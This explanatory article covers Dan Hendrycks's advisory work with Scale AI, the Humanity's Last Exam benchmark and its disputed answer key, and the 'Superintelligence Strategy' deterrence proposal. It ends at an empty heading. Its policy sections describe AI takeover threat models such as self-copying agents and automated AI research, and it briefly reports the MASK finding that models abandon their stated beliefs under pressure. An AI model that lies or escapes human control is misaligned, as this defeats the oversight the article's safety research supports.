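# Dan Hendrycks's Advisory Role at Scale AI and His Joint Work with Alexandr Wang

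## What was Hendrycks's role at Scale AI, and how did it begin and end?

Dan Hendrycks is an American machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. In November 2024 news came out that he had become an adviser to Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models and tests finished ones. He was already advising xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and he reportedly went on to advise Meta. Such an adviser gives advice from outside the company, is neither an employee nor a board member, and has no formal power over its decisions. Hendrycks worked with Scale and Alexandr Wang, then its chief executive, to produce the test Humanity's Last Exam and the policy paper "Superintelligence Strategy", both in early 2025. By the evening of 18 November 2026 he had stopped advising AI companies.

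### Hendrycks, CAIS and the xAI post

Hendrycks was already well known in his field when he received his doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2022. In 2016 he had introduced GELU, a mathematical function that governs how strongly each unit in a neural network passes on its signal. Leading models use it more than any other function of its kind, according to *Dan Hendrycks*, a short biography from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In 2020 he was the main author of the paper that introduced MMLU, a fixed set of tasks with known answers that was for years one of the standard benchmarks for comparing language models.

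He founded CAIS with Oliver Zhang in 2022. The organisation does research, tries to bring more people into AI safety, and lobbies and informs policymakers. It became widely known in May 2023 for a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TIME reported in a 2023 profile of Hendrycks that more than 500 prominent academics and industry leaders had signed it. He told the magazine that he worried more about an arms race between militaries than about competition between companies. He estimated an 80% chance that such a race, if it happened, would lead to a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity.

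The xAI post grew out of a criticism in the CAIS newsletter, which Hendrycks edits. In spring 2023, when reports spread that Musk would found a new AI organisation, the newsletter's writers warned that this would probably increase competition between developers and leave them less time for safety. Hendrycks then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI employee, to ask how the company planned to approach safety, and his recruitment followed. He did not meet Musk until late in the interviews. When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, Hendrycks was its safety adviser.

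He told TIME that he stood by the warning. He argued that Musk's money would make xAI a leading company whether or not Hendrycks joined, and that he would rather be there to advise on making its systems safe. He took a salary of $1 a year and no shares in the company to avoid a conflict of interest, which is any financial or other interest that could bias someone's professional judgement, even if it never does.

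Hendrycks kept his post at CAIS throughout. He was still its executive director in June 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), which announced a considerable expansion. CAIS was setting up a Washington body, the Frontier Security Institute, to connect AI developers with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. Its new president, Devin Kim, had a history at both Scale AI and xAI, as Hendrycks did. Kim had been an engineer at Scale AI and then an early employee at xAI, where he led work on training tools and research infrastructure for the company's Grok models.

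### What Scale AI sells

Wang founded Scale in 2016 with Lucy Guo, when he was a 19-year-old student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The company began with data labelling. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, need many street images with the pedestrians and other vehicles marked, so that a model can learn to recognise them. Language models later created demand for people to compare or score a model's answers. The developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Scale finds much of its labour through two subsidiaries, Remotasks for images and Outlier for language models. Outlier often recruits people with advanced degrees.

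Scale AI's customers have included OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and General Motors. OpenAI named Scale its preferred partner for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 in August 2023. The US Department of Defense has been a client since 2020, and Scale has built language-model products for military use. Scale's revenue in 2024 was $870 million.

Scale's other business is evaluation, which is closer to Hendrycks's own work. In 2023 Scale set up a research arm, the Safety, Evaluation and Alignment Lab, which tests language models. The company also runs a red team, which attacks models to find out where they fail. In August 2024 Scale signed an agreement on research and testing with the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's body for evaluating advanced models. In February 2025 Scale became one of the institute's outside evaluators.

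The two lines of business support each other. In April 2025 Scale released a platform that tests a customer's model on benchmarks, finds its weaknesses, and flags where more training data, which Scale sells, would help. A respected researcher on benchmarks and safety was clearly useful to such a company, apart from anything he might say about its own risks.

### The appointment of November 2024

Goldman (2024) reported Hendrycks's new role in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, published in Fortune on 13 November. Her source was Hendrycks's LinkedIn profile, and Scale did not immediately respond to her request for comment. Since 13 November is the date of the report, Hendrycks may have started somewhat earlier.

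Hendrycks told Goldman in a statement that he and Scale had spent the past year collaborating on research and evaluating the safety and capabilities of models, and that, as in his other advisory roles, he held no equity. He joked that the job paid twelve times his xAI role, "namely $12 a year instead of $1." The common account that Scale also paid him $1 is therefore wrong, though the difference doesn't matter, since both sums are tokens and neither could plausibly sway anyone. The statement is the only first-hand evidence on the terms of the role, and it covers only money, not how much time he gave, whom he reported to, or whether he signed any agreement about confidentiality or public criticism.

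The year of collaboration is easier to check. In March 2024, eight months before the appointment, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of how much a language model knows that would help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. It also covered "unlearning", further training meant to remove such knowledge while leaving the model's other abilities intact. The last two names on the long author list, where senior researchers usually appear in this field, are Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks. At least nine other authors share Wang's institutional affiliation, so the collaboration extended beyond the heads of the two organisations. CAIS and Scale were also preparing Humanity's Last Exam by September 2024, before the appointment.

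Hendrycks was already Scale's research partner when he became an adviser, and their joint work continued afterwards much as before. This could mean that the title was close to a formality, or equally that he was less of an outsider than the word "adviser" suggests.

Goldman wrote that Scale could benefit from Hendrycks's connections throughout the AI industry, and that he might help it strengthen its ties to the incoming Trump administration. Donald Trump had won the presidential election the week before. Goldman described Hendrycks as close to Musk, who had supported Trump's campaign and was about to head the new Department of Government Efficiency. Scale already had a link to Trump's team through its managing director, Michael Kratsios. He had been chief technology officer in Trump's first administration and, according to a Politico report that Goldman cited, was working on technology policy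 for the transition.

This is a reporter's inference, and neither Scale nor Hendrycks confirmed it. Scale did want to influence the new administration, and in January 2025 it bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that appealed to Trump to "win the AI war". But it probably did not need Hendrycks for that, since Kratsios was a far more direct channel. Hendrycks had spent the summer of 2024 on the losing side of a bitter fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI that he had helped draft and that much of the technology industry opposed. Critics had also attacked his stake in Gray Swan, an AI auditing company. The research partnership is enough to explain the appointment, though Scale may have valued both the research and the politics.

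### Meta buys into Scale

Wang still headed Scale in March 2025, when he, Hendrycks and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt published "Superintelligence Strategy". Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The podcast episode *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025) introduced the paper to an audience of national-security lawyers that same month. Hendrycks also had an existing connection to Schmidt, having held a fellowship since 2023 from AI2050, a programme of Schmidt's philanthropy.

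Three months later, in June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and made Wang its first chief AI officer, Fortune (2026) reported. Meta was reorganising its AI work after the poor reception of Llama 4, the language model it had released that spring, and Wang was to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The price valued Scale at roughly $29 billion, about double the $14 billion that Goldman had given seven months earlier.

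Meta owns almost half of Scale, but its shares carry no votes. Scale remained a separate business. Jason Droege, its chief strategy officer, took over from Wang, and Francis deSouza became chief executive in the summer of 2026. According to *Alexandr Wang*, Meta's official biography of its new executive, Scale under his leadership helped develop almost every leading model in the industry. The deal put that breadth in question, because a supplier to many competing developers now had one of them as its largest known owner.

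The change put Hendrycks in an awkward position that the terms of his appointment did not address. Meta and Musk's xAI both build large general-purpose models, so since June 2025 he had been advising xAI while also advising Scale, which was 49% owned by one of xAI's rivals. His closest collaborator at Scale had left to run Meta's AI research. Hendrycks had no equity in Scale and gained nothing from the sale, but that did not settle what he could properly discuss with whom.

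It is much less clear when he began to advise Meta. A search found no primary document or established report that gives a starting date, a salary or a description of the work. The MATS biography and a *Community Perspective* profile by Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, both describe him as an adviser to xAI and Scale AI but don't mention Meta. Neither page is dated, but the profile refers to the 2025 edition of a Forbes list, so it was almost certainly finished no earlier than the end of 2024. The omission fits a Meta role that began later, and Wang's move there could easily have led to one. This is still guesswork, because biographies go out of date and their writers may not have known about the role. There is also no good evidence that the Meta post came on the same token terms as the other two.

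### The announcement of 18 November 2026

The best evidence that Hendrycks's advisory roles ended is a remark made at The New York Times' DealBook Summit in New York on Wednesday 18 November 2026, where he sat on a panel about advanced AI. According to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, a report for the technology site The Next Web, the moderator, Michael Barbaro, told the audience that Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier. This matches an announcement attributed to Hendrycks that day, in which he reportedly said he no longer advises AI companies and listed xAI, Scale and Meta as past roles. Barbaro's remark supports the timing and the claim that Hendrycks advised more than one company, but it does not confirm which ones, and the reported list is nearly the only evidence for the Meta role.

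No reliable account of how he worded his stated reason has turned up, but his remarks on the panel show his views that day. He called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as voice models and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. He said companies could keep selling access to their existing models and could spend the time making them more reliable and secure. He used to favour narrow technical rules, he said, but the companies had blocked them for years, and so "we're going to need a more blunt intervention." He also accused Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of having no safety plan. Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink who was also on the panel, objected that enforcing such a pause would require a surveillance state.

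Hendrycks's speech may explain his resignations, but that is an inference from two events on the same day, and he may have had other reasons. He had justified joining xAI in 2023 by arguing that the company would press ahead regardless and was better off with a safety adviser than without one. By November 2026 he wanted governments to make xAI and its competitors halt the largest training runs, a position that would be hard to reconcile with advising companies that carry them out.

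Barbaro's "hours earlier" implies that at least one of the three roles ran until about 18 November, but not necessarily the one at Scale. Hendrycks could have left Scale long before, perhaps when Wang did, and still included it in the list. He would have advised the company for seven months if he left with Wang, or two years if he stayed until November. No available source gives a separate end date for any of the three posts, describes his duties at Scale, or identifies any advice that Scale took from him or turned down.

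## What did CAIS and Scale AI build in Humanity's Last Exam, and how good is it?

The best-known product of Hendrycks's work with Scale is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. CAIS and Scale released it in January 2025, two months after the news of his advisory role, and Nature published the article describing it a year later. At first the leading models answered fewer than one in ten questions correctly, and by late 2026 the best answered about six in ten. The first scores were low partly because of how the organisers picked the questions. Outside reviewers have since found many errors in the benchmark's answers.

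### Motive and division of labour

By late 2024, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, the test Hendrycks had introduced in 2020. Researchers call such a test saturated, because it can hardly show which of the leading models is better. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which Nature published in 2026, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium give this as their reason for building a harder one. Hendrycks reportedly got the idea from Elon Musk, who had remarked that existing tests were "too easy" for advanced AI. IntuitionLabs relays this story second-hand from The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, but it is plausible because Hendrycks had been advising Musk's xAI since 2023.

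CAIS and Scale designed the test together, ran the website that collected the questions, and paid for the model runs, reviews and audits. Long Phan, Alice Gatti and Nathaniel Li of CAIS and Ziwen Han of Scale led the project. Hendrycks, Wang and Summer Yue, Scale's research director, provided "senior supervision", which could mean anything from weekly meetings to approving a final draft. The Nature article lists ten people from CAIS and more than seventy from Scale, and both corresponding authors, Phan and Hendrycks, are from CAIS. So CAIS probably had the larger part in directing the work, and Scale supplied most of the staff. The article does not break down the funding.

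### How the organisers chose the questions

The public call for questions went out on 16 September 2024, according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*. The organisers later extended the deadline from 1 November to 15 November. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question they accepted could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

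Each question had to be original, have one clear answer, and be hard to look up online. Contributors also had to supply the answer and explain it in detail. The organisers ruled out open-ended questions, matters of opinion and anything related to weapons of mass destruction.

The organisers' software tested each question on several leading models before it could reach a human reviewer. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted every question, while o1-mini and o1-preview attempted only those without images. A question that called for a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

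Reviewers with graduate degrees then graded the questions in their own fields and suggested improvements. Each question received one to three of these reviews, and about 6,000 candidate questions remained. In a second round, organisers and trained reviewers approved questions for the final set. The reviewers checked whether a question met the guidelines, but the organisers did not expect them to verify the whole solution. A review took about three to five minutes, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, the preprint of the Nature article (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025).

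The first release had 3,000 questions, the number still given in UK Government BEIS's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a guide to running the test. CAIS and Scale then ran a scheme until 21 March 2025 that paid members of the public to report errors. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with web search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. Scale AI announced the final set of 2,500 questions on 3 April 2025 on its results page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, and noted that models scored about the same on it as on the earlier set.

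The organisers also hold a private set of questions. If a model does much better on the public questions than on comparable private ones, it was probably trained on the public ones. Thousands of late submissions arrived after the release, and the organisers used them to build a second private set.

One published sample question is about a small oval bone that hummingbirds have on each side of the body, embedded in the sheet of tendon where a tail muscle attaches. The test-taker must say how many paired tendons this bone supports. The answer is a single number, so a computer can mark it easily, but few people other than specialists in bird anatomy would know it. Other samples require translating a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone or listing the closed syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew.

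HLE is less a test of obscure facts than these samples suggest. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, followed by biology and medicine (11%), computer science and AI (10%), physics (9%), and humanities and social science (9%). About 14% of the questions require the model to understand an image, and 24% are multiple-choice.

### The first scores

The organisers asked each model for an explanation, an answer, and its confidence from 0% to 100%. They used OpenAI's o3-mini model to compare each answer with the key, so that a fraction and the equivalent decimal would both count as right.

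The confidence figures give a second score, the calibration error, which is the gap between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model that claims 50% confidence on a set of questions gets half of them right. HLE uses a root-mean-square version of this measure. The evaluator sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence and computes

calibration error = √[ Σ (n_b / N) × (a_b − c_b)² ]

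where n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total number of answers, a_b is the share of the group that is right, and c_b is the group's average confidence. Squaring makes large gaps count for more. A model that claimed 90% confidence on every question and got 8% right would have a calibration error of 82 percentage points.

The Nature article gives these results:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
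|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1 | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 | 88 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 |
| DeepSeek R1 (text-only questions) | 8.5 | 73 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (after release) | 7.8 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (after release) | 21.6 | 72 |
| GPT-5 (after release) | 25.3 | 50 |

The organisers used the first four models in the table to filter every question. They discarded nearly every question those models could answer, so the models were bound to do badly. The models scored above zero mainly because a model can answer the same question differently on a second try and sometimes guesses a multiple-choice answer correctly. A commentary from the University of Sydney (2026) also attributes the low first scores to the filter. The organisers warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

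The questions were hard for models of that generation in general, not only for the four used to filter them. DeepSeek R1 was not used in the filtering and still scored only 8.5%, and Claude 4 Sonnet, released months later, did no better. However, the exact scores of the four filtering models mean very little.

The calibration errors are harder to attribute to the test's design. A model should report low confidence on questions it cannot answer, however those questions were chosen. Most of these models instead gave wrong answers with high confidence. GPT-5 did clearly better, but its calibration error was still large, at 50%.

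### Errors in the answer key

This kind of filter also tends to let mistakes through. If the contributor's answer is wrong and the model's is right, the software marks the model wrong and the question passes. For illustration, suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and the models solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190, but nearly all of the 50 faulty ones survive, so the share with wrong answers rises from 5% to about 21%. HLE therefore needed careful human checking after the filter, and a review of a few minutes could not provide it.

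FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, made the best-known criticism in 2025. It used human review and AI analysis of the published literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse concluded about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had incorrect or misleading answers. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted. The finding covers only two fields, in which published evidence often conflicts, so it is weak evidence about mathematics, the largest part of the test.

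The organisers responded with their own audits. They recruited students from leading American universities to work through a sample of 200 questions in full, and took disputed cases back to the question's author until everyone agreed. After removing or revising questions with similar faults, they repeated the audit on a new sample of 200. Phan and colleagues put the total audited at 300 questions, a discrepancy that neither version explains. The organisers finally estimated that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of the public set.

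A separate review by several experts found disagreement of about 18% in the fields that FutureHouse had criticised. The organisers found that the figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, and they argued that this rule explained most of the gap with FutureHouse. They also argued that some answers come from a contributor's own laboratory work and do not appear in the literature, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the options given.

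The point about multiple reviewers is fair, since one expert can easily miss an old paper that settles a question. The defence based on unpublished laboratory work is weaker, because answers that outsiders cannot check are a poor basis for a public test. More than one question in seven is in dispute, even by the organisers' own figures.

An error rate of this size limits the score a model can get by answering correctly. If 10% of the answer key is wrong, a model that is always right will score about 90%. If all of the organisers' 15.4% are errors, the limit is about 85%. A model that scored well above the limit would have to reproduce the key's mistakes, probably because it had seen the key.

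For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They work at the Chinese company Alibaba, mostly outside the team that makes its Qwen models. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its explanation, and several leading models attempted it eight times. Alibaba's own experts then approved 668 questions unchanged. Where a faulty question looked repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections and the in-house experts settled on a final version, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain because specialists disagreed or the reviewers lacked the expertise to decide.

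More than 668 questions are sound, because many of the revised ones had faults only in the written explanation, which does not affect a model's score. The reported score gains imply that Alibaba changed the wording or answer of roughly 650 questions, about a quarter of the test, and some of those changes only corrected notation. But where an answer needed correction, the most common reason in every subject was that it was simply wrong.

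One such correction is debatable. In speculative decoding, which speeds up language models, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the target accepts a proposal when both are the same model. The original answer was below 1, because different routines on a graphics chip produce slightly different numbers. The reviewers changed it to exactly 1, since in theory the chance of acceptance is min(1, P_target / P_draft) and the two probabilities are equal. Their answer is better for a question about the algorithm, but the contributor was describing a real effect of the hardware.

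The corrections raised scores by about 8 to 12 percentage points. GPT-5.2 went from 33% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 40% to 48%. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52%. Calibration improved too, since models had been losing marks for confident answers that were right. The order of the models did not change, so the errors had little effect on comparisons between models, which are what most people use HLE for.

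These gains may be somewhat overstated. Models helped check the answers and suggest corrections, so the corrected key may be biased towards answers that models already give, although human experts made the final decisions. Qwen's own model gained 8 points, no more than its competitors, so the company does not seem to have favoured it.

In the Nature article, CAIS and Scale promised HLE-Rolling, a version of the test with regular corrections and new questions, and they have since launched it, according to Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam*.

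### The scores of late 2026 and what they mean

At launch, the organisers thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. But the record on 12 February 2026 was 48.4%, held by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Scale's ranking of 1 May, which Wikiwand reproduces, had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 46.4% and a calibration error of 51%. Muse Spark, from the division Wang now runs at Meta, scored 40.6%.

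Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 (61.4%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (59.1%), have the best independently measured scores of late 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*. That ranking is undated, and models released in November 2026 may have done better. If the answer key is wrong on 15.4% of the questions, and Opus 5.5 matched none of those errors, it answered about 73% of the remaining questions correctly.

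HLE is no longer central to model testing. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, now lists it among its older tests on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The company's overall index instead gives a 10% weight to HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions divided equally between reasoning and knowledge.

Live Science also reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields. The main text of the Nature article does not include this result. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the error rate, since an expert who was always right would score about 85% on the whole set. There is no good human baseline for HLE, and no single person could come close to the leading models across all of its subjects.

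A high score shows that a model can answer difficult, specialised questions with fixed answers, and the rise from 8% to 61% in under two years is far too large for errors or luck to explain. Some of the rise could come from training on the public questions, which is why there is a private set. The organisers also said that a high score alone would not show that a model can do research on its own or has general intelligence. Research requires choosing a problem and noticing when an approach is failing, and HLE tests neither.

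Success on hard questions also doesn't guarantee reliability on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), written at Google, contains 544 simple prompts in families of four similar tasks. In one task, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all four tasks in a family. Most of the remaining mistakes were in reading images, so the weakness is narrower than that average suggests.

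### Other joint studies

CAIS and Scale also worked together on tests of things HLE doesn't measure. *The MASK Benchmark* (Richard Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. *Remote Labor Index* (Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects in areas such as design, architecture and data analysis. The best agent at the time completed only 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept.

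## What does "Superintelligence Strategy" argue, and how does it stand up to its critics?

"Superintelligence Strategy", which Hendrycks published with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in March 2025, proposes how states should handle the approach of superintelligence. Its best-known claim is that great powers will deter one another from seeking AI dominance, because each can sabotage the others' AI projects. The authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Critics mostly agree that a rival's superintelligence project could alarm governments, but they doubt that governments would notice it in time or could stop it without risking war. Hendrycks has good answers to some of these objections and weak answers to others. In November 2026 he called for a pause on the largest training runs, an option the paper had advised against.

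### The threats and the rejected strategies

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI could empower rival states and terrorists, and that humans could lose control of it. If only one country had superintelligence, it could develop weapons its rivals could not match, and might find a way to disable their nuclear forces. Its economy could also pull ahead, because AI agents would do the work of skilled employees. Terrorists could use AI in place of an expert virologist or hacker to carry out attacks that now require a state's resources.

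People could lose control of AI gradually, as companies and armies hand it more decisions to keep up with their competitors. Someone could also release an AI agent that copies itself and gathers resources. But the rest of the argument depends mainly on what "Superintelligence Strategy" calls an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds a better one. A lead of a few months could then become too large for anyone to close. Other countries would have reason to fear a recursion whether it went well or badly, because they could end up at the mercy of the state that ran it or of an AI that nobody controlled.

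"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects three existing approaches. A hands-off policy would put no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models, so it would do nothing to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists or hostile states. A moratorium would halt development, either at once or when tests found a hazardous ability. The paper rejects this as unviable because armed forces want those abilities and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. A monopoly strategy would have one country race to superintelligence, perhaps through a state programme like the Manhattan Project. The paper argues that nobody could hide a project of that size, and that rivals would respond with hostile countermeasures rather than accept permanent inferiority.

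### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes combining deterrence through MAIM with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means treating advanced AI chips rather like the ingredients of nuclear or chemical weapons. Governments would track who has the chips, and software built into each chip would report its location. Developers would protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and build in safeguards against requests for help with weapons.

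"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that the United States stay competitive by making more AI chips at home, since it depends heavily on factories in Taiwan, which China might attack. It also proposes building more military drones, making it easier for AI scientists to immigrate, and passing laws that require AI agents to take reasonable care not to harm the public and not to lie. Scale, which already sold AI products to the US military, had an obvious interest in some of these proposals.

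These two parts of the strategy have caused little argument. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, endorse both aims but criticize MAIM.

### How MAIM is meant to work

A government that learns a rival is close to an intelligence recursion has a strong reason to stop the project, because nobody could enforce the rival's promises after the recursion. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed for TIME, suggests that the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. It predicts that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would respond to an American project in much the same way.

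The options escalate in steps. A government would begin with espionage to find out what the rival is doing, and could then try covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. If that failed, it could move to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. The earlier steps give the rival time to back down. If every government expects this response, a bid for dominance looks likely to fail and might start a war, so governments should be less willing to try.

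*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this is already the default. Training the most advanced models requires very large data centres, which are easy to find and hard to protect, and the major powers already have spies and cyber units. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at CAIS, add that data centres give off too much heat to be built underground easily, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

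This situation could easily lead to a hasty attack, so "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends several ways to make it more stable. States would tell each other which projects they would sabotage and how they would escalate. They would prepare cyberattacks so that they don't have to rely on missiles, and build data centres far from cities. Inspections, eventually with help from AI, would distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services. Hendrycks and his co-authors deny that they are calling for attacks. They hope that the delay would eventually allow a slow recursion under human supervision.

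MAIM works only if AI projects stay vulnerable, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden them too much. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to protect model weights. Security would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists but not a major state's intelligence service, and a company could not easily aim for that level.

### When does racing stop paying?

For illustration, suppose that a state gains 100 if its project succeeds, loses 50 if a rival detects and sabotages it, and gets 0 if it stays out of the race. If p is the chance of successful sabotage, the expected value of racing is

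100 × (1 − p) − 50 × p = 100 − 150p

Racing is no longer worthwhile once p, the chance that the rival stops the project, exceeds two thirds. The rival has to detect the project in time and then attack it successfully, so p is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that an attack works. If attacks work 80% of the time, the chance of detection must be above 83% to deter the state. With a 70% chance of detection, p is only 56% and racing is worth 16, so the state races.

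False alarms also weaken deterrence. Suppose a state that stays out of the race still has a 30% chance of losing 50, because a rival may mistake an ordinary data centre for a threat. It now loses 15 on average by staying out, and p must exceed about 77% before racing becomes the worse choice. Good detection therefore strengthens deterrence by reducing false alarms as well as by catching states that race.

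The result also depends on the payoffs. If success is worth 1,000 instead of 100, p has to exceed 95%, and "Superintelligence Strategy" describes the prize as something close to world domination.

### Can rivals see what the other side is doing?

Jason Ross Arnold criticized the strategy's reliance on detecting rivals' AI progress in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, which CAIS funds and Hendrycks edits. Arnold imagines American spies who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. The opposite mistake is to miss a breakthrough that needs few chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors, and senior US policymakers said it had surprised them.

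Arnold also points out that many laboratories do this work at scattered sites, that governments would spread false information about their progress, and that spying on a project can turn into stealing from it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence brings these dangers, with or without MAIM. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to notice it, and they want inspections to replace guesswork.

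Their reply is only partly convincing. Poor intelligence would make any race more dangerous, but MAIM gives governments a reason to act on that intelligence by attacking. It is also unclear how the inspections would begin. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting the development of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. States could get that information through espionage while companies' security stays poor, but a government that took MAIM seriously would have good reason to improve its companies' security.

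### Where is the red line?

Even a government with excellent spies would have to decide what to attack. Wildeford and Delaney expect "salami slicing", in which a country moves towards superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that a model built to write ordinary software also gets better at AI research, and that developers can extend a trained model's abilities in ways they did not foresee.

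In a post on X that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks names a fairly specific red line, which is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested exactly how destructive such an attack would have to be. If talks fail, a country can use a minor act of sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far.

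They are right that a vague threat can deter, though their example is an easier case. Everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, but AI's share of research can rise for years without any event that obvious. Abecassis objects that even a clear line at full automation comes very late and leaves little room for error. He would draw it much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, but a line there would hold back advanced AI in general, along with many of its benefits.

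### Would sabotage work?

Abecassis argues that sabotage would mostly delay a project, because a developer can usually go back to an earlier saved copy if an attack spoils a training run. He cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, which probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. He also reports that American and Chinese teams in AI war games often sabotaged each other's projects, and that he had not yet seen this stop either side, though he admits that the sample is small. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, similarly doubts in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that a few months' delay would be worth much.

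The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to both sides. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, published in May 2025, says that MAIM may be a default. It cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. But North Korea still built the bomb, and Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that a government can often gamble that nobody will go far enough to stop it.

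Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a related problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from RAND, an American policy research organisation. They point out that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. In the illustration, the loss from sabotage would then be roughly 0 rather than 50, and racing would be the better choice unless sabotage were certain to succeed. The threat would have to include something worse than the loss of the project, such as attacks on other targets.

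Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. A state that insisted on racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would warn everyone else of its intentions. This is plausible, but it only defends MAIM as a way to slow a rival down, which is much less than "Superintelligence Strategy" promised. Hendrycks and Khoja still say that in practice no state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected such a response.

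### Could the threats cause the war?

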